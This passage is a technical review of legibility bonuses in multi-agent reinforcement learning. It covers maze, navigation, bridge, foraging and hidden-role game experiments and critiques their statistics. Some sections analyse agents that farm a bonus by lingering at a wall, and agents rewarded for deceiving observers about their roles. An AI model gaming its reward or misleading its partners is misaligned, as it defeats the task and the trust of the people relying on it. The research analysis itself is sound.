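In the two-exit example, a step left earns 0.8. If walking into a wall on the left counts as a step left, the agent can stay where it is and earn 0.8 at every step, for a total of 8 with γ = 0.9. If it instead reaches the exit in five steps, it earns 3.3 from the posterior and a point for success, worth 0.66 after discounting. At a weight of 1, it will stay at the wall. Ignoring the penalty for moving, staying there is better at any weight above about 0.14, or above about 0.013 with γ = 0.99. Under the gain bonus, walking into the wall forever would earn at most 0.69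 nats, because the observer soon has nothing left to learn from it.

Liu and colleagues object that the completeness of PoL-MDP is hard to guarantee, and lingering is one way it could fail. A designer can remove the incentive to linger by continuing to give the agent the maximum reward of 1 per step after it reaches the goal. Subtracting 1 from every reward also works, because no step then gives more than zero and the agent loses 0.2 each time it lingers at the wall.

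## What the experiments with teams found

A bounded bonus may not help the team. Liu et al., Tian et al. and Faria et al. each tested whether an agent that makes its private information clear helps its partner with the task. They used different tasks and versions of the reward. The observer usually recognised the goal sooner, but task results improved less, and not in every case. The best-known improvement comes from a comparison that changed two things at once.

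### The maze with four exits

Liu and colleagues' maze is a grid of 10 by 16 squares with walls and four exits. The leader and the follower win only if they are at the target exit at the same time. At each step, a player moves one square or stays still. According to the paper, each player earns 1 point for success and loses 0.1 for every square it moves. Both learn by Q-learning with a table of estimates, and the follower's table takes its current guess of the exit as an input.

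They compared this pair with five other methods and ran each five or six times. In *independent Q-learning*, each player learns from its own reward and treats the other player as part of the environment. *Value decomposition* (VDN) trains the players together and assumes that the value of a joint action is the sum of one estimate per player. QMIX replaces the sum with a neural network, and MAVEN is a version of QMIX that explores more. MADDPG trains each player's policy with a *critic*, a network that rates actions based on what all the players observe and do.

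They also tried the bonus with two other single-agent algorithms. A *deep Q-network* (DQN) is Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table of value estimates. *SARSA* keeps the table of estimates but updates each one using the action the learner takes next, including random exploration, whereas Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimated value. The results table gives the task scores after 250,000 episodes, with the spread between runs.

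| Method | Score | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with the bonus | 0.89 ± 0.05 | 1.3 |
| Independent Q-learning | 0.54 ± 0.03 | 0.2 |
| Value decomposition (VDN) | 0.49 ± 0.46 | 7.8 |
| MADDPG | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 3.4 |
| QMIX | −0.09 ± 0.30 | 10.3 |
| DQN with the bonus | −0.11 ± 0.13 | 12.8 |
| SARSA with the bonus | −0.19 ± 0.07 | 0.8 |
| MAVEN | −0.22 ± 0.02 | 17.8 |

Q-learning with the bonus beat independent Q-learning by 0.35 points, far more than either method's score varied between runs. Its lead of 0.40 over value decomposition is less certain, because value decomposition's scores had a spread of 0.46. If that spread is a standard deviation, the standard error over five or six runs is about 0.2, so the lead is only about two standard errors.

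A pair that never moves scores exactly zero, and MADDPG probably learned to do that. DQN and SARSA scored below zero, even with the bonus. Changing the learning algorithm changed the score by about one point, nearly three times the gap between the best method and independent Q-learning. SARSA's low score is surprising because SARSA differs from Q-learning only in how it updates the table, and Liu and colleagues don't explain the result.

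The printed penalty of 0.1 per move is hard to reconcile with these scores. A player that earns 1 point and ends with 0.89 can have made only about one move. If the score adds both players' rewards, the pair made about eleven moves, which is very few for a maze of this size. The SARSA pairs failed in about four episodes out of five, yet at 0.1 per move their score would mean only four to six moves per episode. A penalty of 0.01 fits much better, since it implies about eleven moves for a winning player and about forty for one trained with SARSA.

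If the real penalty was 0.01 per move, the bonus was ten times larger relative to the penalty than it would be with the printed figure. At β = 0.1, a truth-first bonus can total 0.14 points, as much as a player loses in fourteen moves. A bonus that large could hurt performance by itself, so the poor results at β = 0.1 would no longer be evidence that the program used a smoothed, belief-first divergence.

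### Better recognition did not always mean better results

Liu and colleagues measured recognition in two ways. The *prediction correctness ratio* is the share of episodes in which the follower identifies the right exit. The *prediction time ratio* is the step at which the follower settles on the right exit, divided by the length of the episode. For example, settling at step 15 of a 50-step episode gives a ratio of 0.3.

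With Q-learning and no bonus, the follower was right about the goal in fewer than 70% of episodes and needed nearly half the episode to identify it. Both figures improved steadily as the bonus weight β rose, until the follower was right almost every time and needed only about a quarter of the episode. However, the team's reward was higher at β = 0.01 than at 0.1, even though recognition was better at 0.1. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger weight made the agents focus too much on showing their intentions at the expense of finishing the task.

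The time ratio can make a slow leader look better than it is. A follower that recognises the exit at step 10 scores 0.5 if the episode lasts 20 steps and 0.25 if it lasts 40, though it has learned nothing sooner. This is a particular concern at β = 0.1, where the lower reward may mean that episodes were longer. The correctness ratio is limited because the leader is rewarded for improving the same recogniser's belief, and the follower keeps adjusting that recogniser to the leader's past episodes. A high ratio shows that this follower can infer the leader's goal, but an observer that hasn't trained with the leader might not do so as well.

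With SARSA and no bonus, the follower identified the exit in only 40% of episodes, usually near the end. The bonus greatly improved recognition and lowered the time ratio to about 25%, but the success rate rose only from 15% to 20%. Most SARSA pairs evidently had some other problem, since they did not reach the exit together even when the follower knew which one was right. With DQN, the bonus raised the success rate by 10 percentage points. Both success rates fell again when the bonus had the larger weight, sharply for DQN.

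### What the maze comparison isolates

The comparison between 0.89 and 0.54 doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus, because Liu and colleagues' pair also had a goal recogniser, and independent Q-learning, as they describe it, had neither. A recogniser helps even if the leader does nothing to reveal its goal. Its Bayesian belief keeps the evidence from the leader's earlier moves, while a follower that sees only the current positions can't tell which way the leader came.

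Separating the two would require comparing Q-learning with the recogniser at β = 0 and at β = 0.01. Liu and colleagues ran the β = 0 version but report only how well the follower recognised the exit, not a task score. The recogniser could therefore account for much of the 0.35 points or very little.

The β = 0 runs with SARSA and DQN isolate the effect of the bonus, because the recogniser is present both with and without it. Success was 5 and 10 percentage points higher with the bonus, though both algorithms performed badly overall. This is evidence that a small bonus can help, but it is much weaker than the headline scores suggest, because results from five or six runs can easily differ by 5 points by chance, and Liu and colleagues give no statistical test.

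The paper also presents shorter training as an advantage of its method. Q-learning with the bonus trained faster than the neural-network methods, but mostly because it looks up values in a table. Independent Q-learning, which also uses a table, took less than a sixth as long as Q-learning with the bonus. With a neural network, the bonus method took 12.8 hours to train, longer than every competitor except MAVEN.

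### Three agents in a chain

The navigation task is harder. Three agents move continuously among six landmarks and several round obstacles. Only one agent knows which landmark is the target, and it has to lead the other two there. Each follower can watch only the agent ahead of it, so a mistake by the second agent is likely to mislead the third. Liu and colleagues trained each method for 40,000 episodes. Scores are negative, and higher is better.

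| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| DDPG with the bonus | −1.39 ± 0.06 |
| TD3 with the bonus | −1.55 ± 0.03 |
| DQN with the bonus | −1.88 ± 0.12 |
| Value decomposition (VDN) | −1.88 ± 0.15 |
| Central V | −1.95 ± 0.12 |
| MADDPG | −2.01 ± 0.11 |
| QTRAN, base version | −2.05 ± 0.13 |
| MATD3 | −2.14 ± 0.13 |
| QTRAN, alternative version | −2.94 ± 0.10 |

DDPG is a single-agent algorithm for continuous actions, and MADDPG is its multi-agent counterpart. TD3 and MATD3 refine these two. Central V trains the agents with one shared critic, and QTRAN is another way of splitting a team's value among its members.

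DDPG with the bonus scored 0.62 higher than its natural comparison, MADDPG, and TD3 with the bonus scored 0.59 higher than its own, MATD3. Both differences are several times the spread between runs. Deep Q-networks with the bonus scored the same as value decomposition, which is their natural comparison because it also combines separate value estimates. The advantage of the bonus therefore depends on the algorithm here too, though less than in the maze.

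None of these comparisons separates the effect of the bonus from that of the recogniser. Liu and colleagues state that the competing methods used neither. Their followers also had an LSTM that remembered the path of the agent ahead, which would help in this task even with an uncooperative leader. They report no navigation score with the bonus turned off (β = 0), and no figures for how often the second and third agents identified the landmark. The results show that the full method can work with continuous movement and more than two agents, but not how much the bonus contributes.

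### The same team with and without the bonus

Tian and colleagues provide cleaner tests. One is the task with the Guide and the Listener, which they call Silent Guide. Both players receive the same reward, which is the negative of the Listener's distance from the goal. The researchers trained the pair five times with the bonus and five times without it.

With the bonus, the Guide walked to the goal and the Listener followed. Without it, the Listener learned to ignore the Guide and went to the middle of the three landmarks, which is about the best it can do without knowing which one is right. The paper reports that the pair with the bonus did significantly better.

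This is surprising because the task reward already encouraged the Guide to be informative. The Guide's own position didn't affect the reward, so it could walk to the goal without penalty, and it received the same reward as the Listener. But the pair could still get stuck like the leader and follower in the grid, with one partner sending no signals and the other ignoring them. The bonus helped them get past this by rewarding the Guide for signaling before the Listener had learned to respond.

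The belief networks probably strongly influenced the kind of signal that emerged. Tian and colleagues trained them to predict a naive agent's goal from its movements, so a Guide could earn the bonus by moving as a naive agent would when heading for the goal. A newcomer could also understand these movements. A trained Guide also worked with a Listener that had no belief network and could only see what the Guide did, and the best reward for that pairing was −0.252.

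The simplest test was a two-player card game with two kinds of card. Player 1 sees its own card and acts, and then Player 2 responds. Under the payoffs, Player 1 should choose action C with one card and action A with the other, which lets Player 2 work out how to respond. The method came close to the best possible reward and did about as well as the Bayesian Action Decoder, an earlier algorithm for such problems. It clearly beat an ordinary policy-gradient learner, which adjusts its action probabilities directly to increase reward. But that learner had no belief network either, so this result has the same weakness as the maze result.

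### Bidding in bridge

Bridge is a more demanding test because a bid is a commitment as well as a signal. Two partners, North and South, take turns naming a contract, and each new contract must be higher than the last. If a player bids high just to describe its hand, the pair may end up with a contract it can't make. Tian and colleagues made the opponents always pass, so the partners only had to exchange information and agree on a good contract.

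The hidden information here is a hand of 13 cards rather than one goal from a short list. The belief network gives each of the 52 cards a separate probability of being in the partner's hand. The bonus uses the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the real hand, so a player earns it for showing which cards it lacks as well as which it holds.

Tian and colleagues trained on 1.5 million prepared deals, tested on 30,000 others, and averaged the results over six training runs. To score a contract, they dealt the remaining cards to the opponents at random twenty times and calculated how many tricks the pair would win with perfect play. They divided the points by the largest possible score. All the players started from a network trained to predict each contract's value from a single hand. That network scored 0.038.

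One comparison kept the same networks and training schedule but set the weight of the bonus to zero. This version learned faster at first, which makes sense because it wasn't building a convention. Later it learned more slowly and fell behind the version with the bonus. A player that ignored its partner also started quickly, then stopped improving and lost its lead after about 400 learning iterations. The paper presents these results as learning curves and doesn't state the final difference, so they are good evidence that the bonus eventually helps, but poor evidence of how much.

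The weight on the bonus started at 5 and fell gradually during training. The players therefore learned to inform each other early, when the bonus was large, and refined their bidding later, when the score for the contract mattered more. A shrinking bonus may help players find a convention without permanently changing their goal, but Tian and colleagues didn't compare it with a constant weight, so this benefit is untested.

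The partners learned to understand each other's bids. Bridge players estimate a hand's strength in high card points, with 4 for an ace, 3 for a king, 2 for a queen and 1 for a jack. When a player opened with one spade, its hand contained 11.2 points on average, 4.5 of them in spades, and its partner estimated 11.1 and 4.6. After a pass, the average was 5.4 points and the partner's estimate was 5.3. The estimates were less accurate for high opening bids. Players who opened with four clubs held an average of 5.3 points in diamonds, but their partners expected 4.0. There are no equivalent figures for players trained without the bonus, so some of this agreement may have come from the belief network alone.

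Even the players that could recall only the latest bid scored 0.065, well above the starting score.

The comparison with Yeh and Lin's method, the previous best for this problem, is less informative. Their method used different networks for different stages of the bidding and a hand-written rule for choosing the final contract. It did much worse without that rule, and Tian and colleagues couldn't reproduce its published result without the original preprocessing of the training data.

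### A clearer leader with the same follower

Faria and colleagues changed only how the leader behaved. In both conditions, the follower used Bayesian inference to identify the next target and then took the most efficient actions. The leader either acted efficiently too or followed a policy trained on the single-action posterior.

This design solves the recogniser problem, but it tests legible behaviour in general, not the KL bonus. Faria and colleagues also trained their legible leader differently from Liu and colleagues' leader. They first trained a whole team on the task reward, then fixed the follower's policy and trained a new leader on the legibility reward instead of the task reward. The second stage therefore did not directly reward the leader for fast teamwork.

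In the foraging task, the pair has to collect six items of food in an order that only the leader knows. Neither player can pick up an item alone. Faria and colleagues used seven grid sizes, from 5 × 5 to 20 × 20, and ran 250 simulations per condition on each. Both conditions had the same starting positions and food sequences. They removed one simulation from each condition on the 5 × 5 and 6 × 6 grids, and five from each on the 7 × 7 grid, because the program had failed to register a pick-up. So few removals, equal across conditions, can't have affected the results much.

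The legible team finished in significantly fewer steps on five of the seven grids. On the other two, the averages were almost the same, at 38 steps against 39 on the 5 × 5 grid and 54 against 55 on the 8 × 8. The follower recognised the next item sooner on every grid, by between half a step and one step per item on grids up to 8 × 8 and by between about 8 and 17 steps per item on the larger ones.

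The test statistic, the Mann-Whitney U, also shows how consistent the gains were. It comes from comparing every legible run with every efficient run. Dividing it by the number of pairs gives the chance that a randomly chosen legible run beats a randomly chosen efficient one, where 50% means no difference.

| Grid | Legible team finishes sooner | Follower recognises the item sooner |
|---|---|---|
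| 5 × 5 | no significant difference | 57% |
| 6 × 6 | 58% | 61% |
| 7 × 7 | 60% | 62% |
| 8 × 8 | no significant difference | 72% |
| 10 × 10 | 59% | 76% |
| 15 × 15 | 59% | 79% |
| 20 × 20 | 57% | 75% |

The advantage in recognition grew with the size of the grid, but the chance of finishing first stayed just below 60%. On the 8 × 8 grid, the follower saved between half a step and one step per item, or three to six steps over the whole task, but the team finished only one step sooner. The leader's longer routes probably offset most of the saving.

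Two of the printed p-values seem to be missing a zero. For recognition on the 5 × 5 grid, the paper gives p = 0.08 but calls the result significant, and the U value corresponds to about 0.008. For finishing time on the 6 × 6 grid, it gives 0.03, but the U value corresponds to about 0.003. The null results on the 5 × 5 and 8 × 8 grids may hide small differences, because the test treats the runs in the two conditions as unrelated even though they shared the same starting positions. A test on matched pairs would have been more sensitive.

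The pursuit task has two hunters and seven prey, and only the leading hunter knows the order in which to catch them. The prey always move as far from the hunters as they can. Faria and colleagues ran 200 simulations per condition on each of three grids. On the 10 × 10 grid, the legible team caught all the prey in about 90 steps, 20% fewer than the efficient team's 113 or so. The teams did not differ significantly on the larger grids, where both took about 135 steps (15 × 15) and 315 steps (20 × 20).

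The follower identified the next prey between 1 and 2.5 steps sooner on the two smaller grids. On the largest grid, it took about 41 steps in both conditions. On the 15 × 15 grid, the follower recognised the prey sooner, but the team was no faster. Faria and colleagues suggest that in a large space, a leader that takes time to signal lets the prey gather, whereas an efficient leader heads straight for them. In foraging, a food item stays where it is during a detour, so the leader loses less by making its goal clear.

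### Tasks that were built for signalling

The experimenters designed or adjusted most of these tasks so that sharing information would matter. Liu and colleagues describe theirs, in the abstract of the journal version, as emulating a "legibility-needed scenario". Faria and colleagues set the food levels so that one player couldn't collect the food alone. In bridge, Tian and colleagues found that cautious players tended to pass with all but the best hands. So when a pair passed twice, they gave it a penalty equal to the best score it could have made, instead of the zero it would get under the official rules.

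This is a sensible way to study signalling, but the results can't show how often an ordinary team task would benefit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the method would perform in other environments, and they propose testing it next on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battles between teams of units. Units in such a game often share an obvious goal, so a bonus for revealing it would add little.

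In planning research, Persiani and Hellström made plans more legible in several standard problems and found that this generally reduced efficiency. Some problems left much less room to improve legibility than others. If every sensible plan for a goal begins with the same ten steps, no reward can make those steps informative without making the plan worse.

As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the maze or navigation experiments. *Automate Legibility through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses the same problem with a method that learns the legibility function alongside the task reward instead of using a fixed formula. Its experiments in several problem domains support the new method but don't test whether the original gains can be replicated.

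The closest later test used the bonus in reverse. Sane and colleagues compared several ways of training an agent in games with hidden roles. One of them, Bayesian Belief Manipulation, gives the agent a reward for hiding equal to −log(π(a|s,g*)/m(a)), which is the gain bonus with its sign changed. The agent won 24% of its games of Avalon with this reward and 34% without it. In Rescue-the-General, it won 5% with the reward and 10% without. It also scored lower with the reward in a third game, about collecting coins.

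None of these differences is much larger than its standard error, so even together they are weak evidence. Sane and colleagues think the reward made the agent so cautious at every step that the others could tell it was hiding something. The drop in maze performance at β = 0.1 may be a cooperative version of the same problem, in which the leader attends too much to its partner's belief and too little to the game.

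A clear signal is also useful only if the observer uses it. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), a benchmark for models that process both images and text, includes a trial in which one character walks towards the box containing a treasure. The model playing the other participant showed no meaningful response to this path until step 8. This was a single trial with a small model in a competitive setting. However, the followers in the maze, foraging and pursuit tasks all had a recogniser built to interpret the leader's actions, and a general-purpose partner may not have one.

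None of the three groups compared its team with one that could send messages. The review *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that signalling through actions often performs worse than explicit communication, because the same action has to both serve the task and carry information. In the maze, a message naming one of four exits would need only two bits. Comparison with a team that had such a channel would have shown how much of the possible gain the bonus captured and how much was lost to the leader's detours.

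## Whether a separate bonus is needed and how much it should weigh

The experiments don't show whether the teams needed a bonus at all. If both players receive the same reward, and the observer acts well on what it infers, an agent that makes its goal clear already earns more. A bonus would then be redundant, or would push the agent to make its goal clearer than the task requires.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a two-player game in which a human knows the reward function, a robot doesn't, and both receive the human's reward. The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though it has no separate term for either. They also prove that in some of these games the human should give up some immediate reward to inform the robot.

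In their example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one item of each kind is worth 1, so a human who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would conclude that the human prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's own items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

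The shared reward also determines when informing the robot is worthwhile. The human should make one of each only if θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). Outside this range, the robot does better to specialise. Averaged over all values of θ, the pair earns about 69.3 with this policy and 69 if the human ignores the robot, so the incentive to inform the robot is small. A fixed-weight bonus would not adjust to the stakes in this way.

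### Whose moves the reward counts

In the opening grid example, the clear route reduces the pair's total from eighteen moves to sixteen. Suppose the leader's share rises from seven moves to nine and the follower's falls from eleven to seven. At 0.1 points per move, the penalties are:

| Plan | Leader's moves | Follower's moves | Penalty for the leader's moves | Penalty for both players' moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
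| Shortest route | 7 | 11 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Clear route | 9 | 7 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

The clear route therefore raises the leader's reward by 0.2 points if that reward counts both players' moves, and lowers it by 0.2 points if it counts only the leader's own.

The maze of Liu and colleagues is in between. Each player is penalized only for its own moves, but both earn a point when they succeed. An earlier meeting benefits the leader a little because the point is discounted less. With γ = 0.9, the leader gains 0.08 points by meeting at step nine instead of step eleven, but loses 0.09 for its two extra moves. With γ = 0.99, it gains only 0.02 and loses 0.19.

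The shared point matters more if the follower might otherwise go to the wrong exit and never meet the leader. Ignoring the discount, a two-move detour increases the expected return if it raises the chance of success by more than 20 percentage points. Without the bonus, the follower misidentified the exit in more than 30% of episodes, so a gain of that size was at least possible.

A designer who controls the task reward can therefore start by adding some of the follower's penalty to the leader's. In the table, the leader adds two moves and the follower saves four, so counting more than half of each follower move is enough to make the clearer behavior better for the leader. This method needs no model of the observer, and it rewards clarity only when clarity helps the follower.

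### Supplying an incentive or helping the agents learn

Sharing the reward isn't always possible. Strouse and colleagues consider an agent that must train alone, perhaps because training with its partner would be expensive or dangerous. The agent can earn only its own reward while training, so they add the information term as a substitute for the joint reward it will earn later.

Information is an imperfect substitute for reward, even in a simple task. Strouse and colleagues argue that with two goals, and an observer who only has to name the right one, maximising information is equivalent to maximising reward. This is true of a single belief, since a more certain observer is right more often, but it can fail for averages over many episodes. Suppose one agent always leaves its observer 80% sure, and the observer is right 80% of the time. Another agent makes its observer certain in 58% of episodes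 and leaves it undecided in the other 42%, so the observer is right 79% of the time. The second agent earns the larger KL bonus, because its average remaining divergence is 0.29 nats instead of 0.50.

A bonus can also help when the reward is fully shared. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the players can coordinate perfectly in advance when they compare policies, and they leave open how two independent learners would find the best pair of policies. In the Silent Guide task of Tian and colleagues, both players had the same reward and the Guide's signals did not reduce it, but the players never learned to use signals without the bonus.

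Other teams do learn to be clear without a bonus. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) introduced Rescue the General, a game in which four blue players know roughly where a general is and must drag him to the edge of the map. At least two of them have to work together, but none knows who the others are. The blue players learned to reveal their team through their actions. They did receive small rewards for reaching the general and moving him closer to the edge, which probably made cooperation easier to discover.

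Even Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add an explicit teaching term in practice. Computing the human's best policy exactly is too expensive in larger problems, so they choose the path that maximises

reward − η × (mismatch)².

The mismatch measures how far the path's features are from those the robot would expect, on average, if it knew the true reward. The weight η was set by cross-validation. In a navigation task with 500 random reward functions, robots that learned from these paths lost significantly less reward through their mistakes than robots that learned from expert demonstrations. So a separate term can be a useful approximation even when the exact shared objective doesn't need one.

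A bonus that only has to help the agents learn can take the potential-based form or shrink during training, as the bonus in bridge does, but one that replaces a missing incentive has to stay in place. Its weight should then reflect how much the partner gains.

To test whether the bonus supplies an incentive or only helps the agents find the clear route, a designer can remove it after training and let them continue learning from the task reward alone. If the leader returns to the shortest route, the bonus was probably supplying an incentive. If it keeps taking the clear route, the bonus was needed only to find it.

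### What β has to be compared with

The weight β converts nats into points of task reward, so its size means little by itself. In the two four-step episodes compared earlier, revealing the goal early instead of late raised the discounted gain bonus by 0.18 nats with γ = 0.9. The next table converts this difference into points. For the belief-first divergence, the observer's remaining belief is assumed to be split equally among the three wrong goals.

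| β | Truth first | Belief first, ε = 10⁻¹⁰ | Penalty for one move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.22 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 2.2 | 0.1 |

At β = 0.01, the weight that worked better in the maze, the bonus gained by revealing the goal early is about a fiftieth of the penalty for one move under the truth-first divergence and less than a quarter of it under the smoothed belief-first divergence. The maze scores suggest that the real penalty was 0.01 per move. If so, the smoothed bonus could offset two extra moves, but the truth-first bonus still couldn't offset one.

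Even a tiny bonus can break ties between equally short routes. In an open grid, an agent has 252 shortest routes to an exit five squares across and five squares up, and some reveal the goal much earlier than others. Any positive β leads the agent to prefer the clearer ones, provided its value estimates are accurate enough to detect a difference of 0.002 points. Walls reduce the number of ties, but tie-breaking may still explain how β = 0.01 could have improved results in the maze. It can't explain the opening example, where the clear route is longer.

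β would have to be much larger to replace a missing incentive. If revealing the goal early saves the follower four moves, worth 0.4 points, β must be about 2.2 for the leader's bonus to equal that saving. The total bonus could then reach 3 points, three times the reward for success. A running penalty would need a weight of only 0.22 to have the same effect.

Another approach is to choose the weight so that the bonus makes up a certain share of the total reward. Aitchison and colleagues, who reward a player for hiding its role, first rescale the hiding reward so that its returns have a variance of 1. They then use a weight of 0.5, because in early tests this supplied about a quarter of the player's reward. They kept the share small so that the player would still focus on winning. This approach makes the weight less sensitive to the choice of units, but choosing the share still requires a judgement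 about how much the player should care about hiding.

They also raise the weight gradually from zero over the first 10 million of 300 million training interactions, so that the player can learn the game before it learns to hide its role. Tian and colleagues do the opposite in bridge. The difference makes sense because bridge partners need some convention before they can bid well together, whereas a player in the rescue game has to know how to move and shoot before hiding its role helps.

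### Limiting the loss at each step

Miura and Zilberstein note that a policy that maximises legibility alone can be arbitrarily worse at the task than the best policy. In one of their examples, a car accelerates towards an intersection to show an oncoming driver that it won't yield. If its planner considers only legibility, it may keep going even when the car in front of it slows down.

Their alternative needs no exchange rate between nats and points. The agent makes its goal as clear as it can, but at every step it may only choose an action a that satisfies

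V*(s) − Q*(s,a) ≤ δ.

V*(s) is the best return available from state s, and Q*(s,a) is the best return after taking action a there. The difference is the return the agent gives up by choosing a, and the designer limits it to δ points of task reward. With δ = 0, the agent can only choose among optimal actions, much as it does with a very small β. In an open grid without a discount, a step in the wrong direction adds two moves and loses 0.2 points, so the agent has to keep to the shortest routes with δ = 0.1 but can take detours with δ = 0.2.

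Miura and Zilberstein also considered limiting the expected loss over the whole run, which is a standard kind of constrained MDP. The usual solution method needs variables for every reachable state, and the number of states can be very large when each includes the observer's belief. The limit at each step is easier to compute but controls the total loss less tightly. An agent with δ = 0.2 can step away, come back and step away again, because each wrong step satisfies the limit. Its total loss can reach δ/(1 − γ), which is ten times δ when γ = 0.9. A designer who can accept a total loss of at most 0.4 points would have to set δ to 0.04, which might rule out a useful two-move detour.

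The limit also depends on what the task reward counts. If it counts only the leader's moves, δ = 0.1 rules out the clear route in the opening example even though it would benefit the team. If it counts both players' moves and allows for the follower's response, the clear route is already the best action and uses none of the allowance.

Another problem for a learning team is that V* and Q* depend on the partner's policy, which keeps changing. Liu and colleagues object similarly to PoL-MDP, which also requires the optimal policy during training. The limit therefore suits a planner with a known partner better than two agents learning together.

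### The same bonus with its sign reversed

Aitchison and colleagues reward agents for hiding their roles with *Bayesian belief manipulation*, which is the gain bonus with its sign reversed. A player receives the sum of these rewards over the other players who are watching, and it earns almost nothing for misleading a player who is already sure of its role.

Aitchison and colleagues gave this reward to the red player in Rescue the General, who has to find and kill the general before the blue team rescues him. They trained four runs with the reward and four without. By the end, the average probability that blue players gave to other players' true roles was 0.62 against a red player with the reward and 0.71 against one without. A blue player who relied only on the number of players in each role would have scored 0.66. They conclude that the deceptive player left the blue team worse informed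 than if they had seen nothing. But the 95% interval for the 0.62 figure is ±0.08, which includes 0.66.

The red player's score rose from −8.71 ± 0.04 to −7.21 ± 0.58, again with 95% intervals. A win is worth 10 points and a loss −10, so if no game timed out, the red player won about 6% of games without the reward and 14% with it. The improvement appeared only at the end of training.

Without the reward, the red player did not learn to hide its role, although the higher score suggests that hiding would have helped it win. The reward seems to have helped the player learn, as in Silent Guide, but in a competitive game. Aitchison and colleagues ask, but did not test, whether an honesty bonus would help the blue team cooperate. Such a bonus would be the ordinary gain bonus.

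### Learning which beliefs help

To set a fixed bonus, the designer must know whether the agent should reveal or hide its goal. In Sane and colleagues' method, *differentiable belief-based opponent shaping*, the agent learns this from the task reward.

1. The agent keeps an estimate of what each observer believes about its role.
2. A network called the belief critic learns to predict the agent's future task reward from its observation and these beliefs.
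3. The program takes a stretch of k steps, applies Bayes' rule k times, and asks the critic how valuable the final beliefs are.
4. It then works out how this value would change if each action had been more or less probable under each role, and adjusts the policy to raise the value.

This adjustment favours revealing the agent's role if the agent earns more when an observer knows it, and hiding the role if the agent earns more when the observer is mistaken. The adjustment also shrinks as the observer becomes certain, because a small change in the logarithm of the true role's likelihood changes the observer's belief b in that role at a rate of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 at b = 0.5 and about 0.05 at b = 0.95.

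Sane and colleagues compared this method with Bayesian belief manipulation and with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, which they trained on the task reward alone. The table shows average win rates in Avalon and the rescue game and average returns in a coin-collecting game, with standard errors.

| Method | Avalon (% won) | Rescue (% won) | Coin game (return) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, task reward only | 34 ± 3 | 10 ± 4 | −4.96 ± 0.15 |
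| Bayesian belief manipulation | 24 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 | −5.31 ± 0.29 |
| Belief-based shaping, k = 1 | 36 ± 11 | 19 ± 7 | −5.00 ± 0.25 |
| Belief-based shaping, k = 3 | 42 ± 9 | 21 ± 14 | −5.01 ± 0.20 |
| Belief-based shaping, k = 5 | 41 ± 4 | 7 ± 2 | −4.23 ± 0.85 |
| Separate estimates for each observer, k = 1 | 56 ± 5 | – | – |
| Separate estimates for each observer, k = 3 | 51 ± 1 | – | – |

The clearest improvement is in Avalon with separate estimates for each observer. With k = 1, the three runs won 49%, 53% and 65% of their games, while the three PPO runs won 29%, 34% and 40%. If the method made no difference, all three of its runs would beat all three PPO runs only one time in twenty.

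The other gains are much less certain. Sane and colleagues say the simpler version with k = 3 strongly outperforms PPO in Avalon, but its lead of 8 percentage points is smaller than its standard error of about 9. The leads in the rescue game with k = 3 and in the coin game with k = 5 are also within one standard error. In the rescue game with k = 5, the method did worse than PPO. Sane and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up over a longer sequence of belief updates.

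Bayesian belief manipulation did poorly on average in Avalon, but its three runs varied widely: two won about 15% of their games, and the third won 44%, more than any PPO run. In the rescue game, the same reward lowered the win rate in this experiment but raised the score in Aitchison and colleagues' experiment. The two groups tested their agents differently, and neither had enough runs to settle whether the reward helps.

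Sane and colleagues trained the agent and its opponents together, so the policies adapted to each other, and the researchers note that the win rates may not carry over to unfamiliar opponents. Aitchison and colleagues used a somewhat harder test, in which each agent faced opponents from all eight of their runs, but those opponents had the same kind of training.

The method replaces the reward per nat set by the designer with a learned estimate of each belief's value, but the designer still has to choose a weight for how strongly that estimate affects the policy. Sane and colleagues tuned this weight separately from the one on the hiding reward. They found that increasing it made the effect easier to see but could hurt performance when the critic or the estimated beliefs were wrong.

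In a cooperative task, a belief critic could learn to value clarity only where the partner uses it. But it learns from the agent's own task reward, so if that reward doesn't count the follower's moves, the critic won't learn to value saving them. It would also struggle at the start of training in a task like Silent Guide, because improving the Listener's belief doesn't increase the Guide's reward until the Listener begins to act on that belief.

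The three games don't test any of this. In the rescue game, the agent is a lone red player with no ally to inform. In Avalon, it is one of two spies, who already know each other in the standard version, so it mainly has to hide its role from the other three players. In the coin game, the agent's role changes between selfish and altruistic, but it never has the same reward as the three players watching it. A low score for the reversed bonus in these games is therefore poor evidence about how the ordinary bonus would affect a team whose members all benefit from knowing the goal.

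## When the real observer differs from the modelled one

The agent earns its bonus by changing a modelled observer's belief, which may differ from the belief of the real observer, its partner. Suppose B is the true exit, C is the only other exit, and the observer starts undecided. The agent detours two steps to the left. In the designer's model, an agent heading for B is more likely to step left than one heading for C. The real observer wrongly believes that a wall blocks the left-hand way to B, so it takes the same steps as evidence for C.

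| | Likelihood of each step if B | Likelihood of each step if C | Belief in B after two steps | Change in divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.94 | −0.63 |
| Real observer | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.92 |

The agent earns a bonus of 0.63 nats for misleading its partner. The mistake isn't visible in the bonus, because the bonus stays below its cap of 0.69 nats and the modelled belief is close to certain. The mistake can show up only in the task reward, when the partner sets off for C.

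### How far the two beliefs can drift apart

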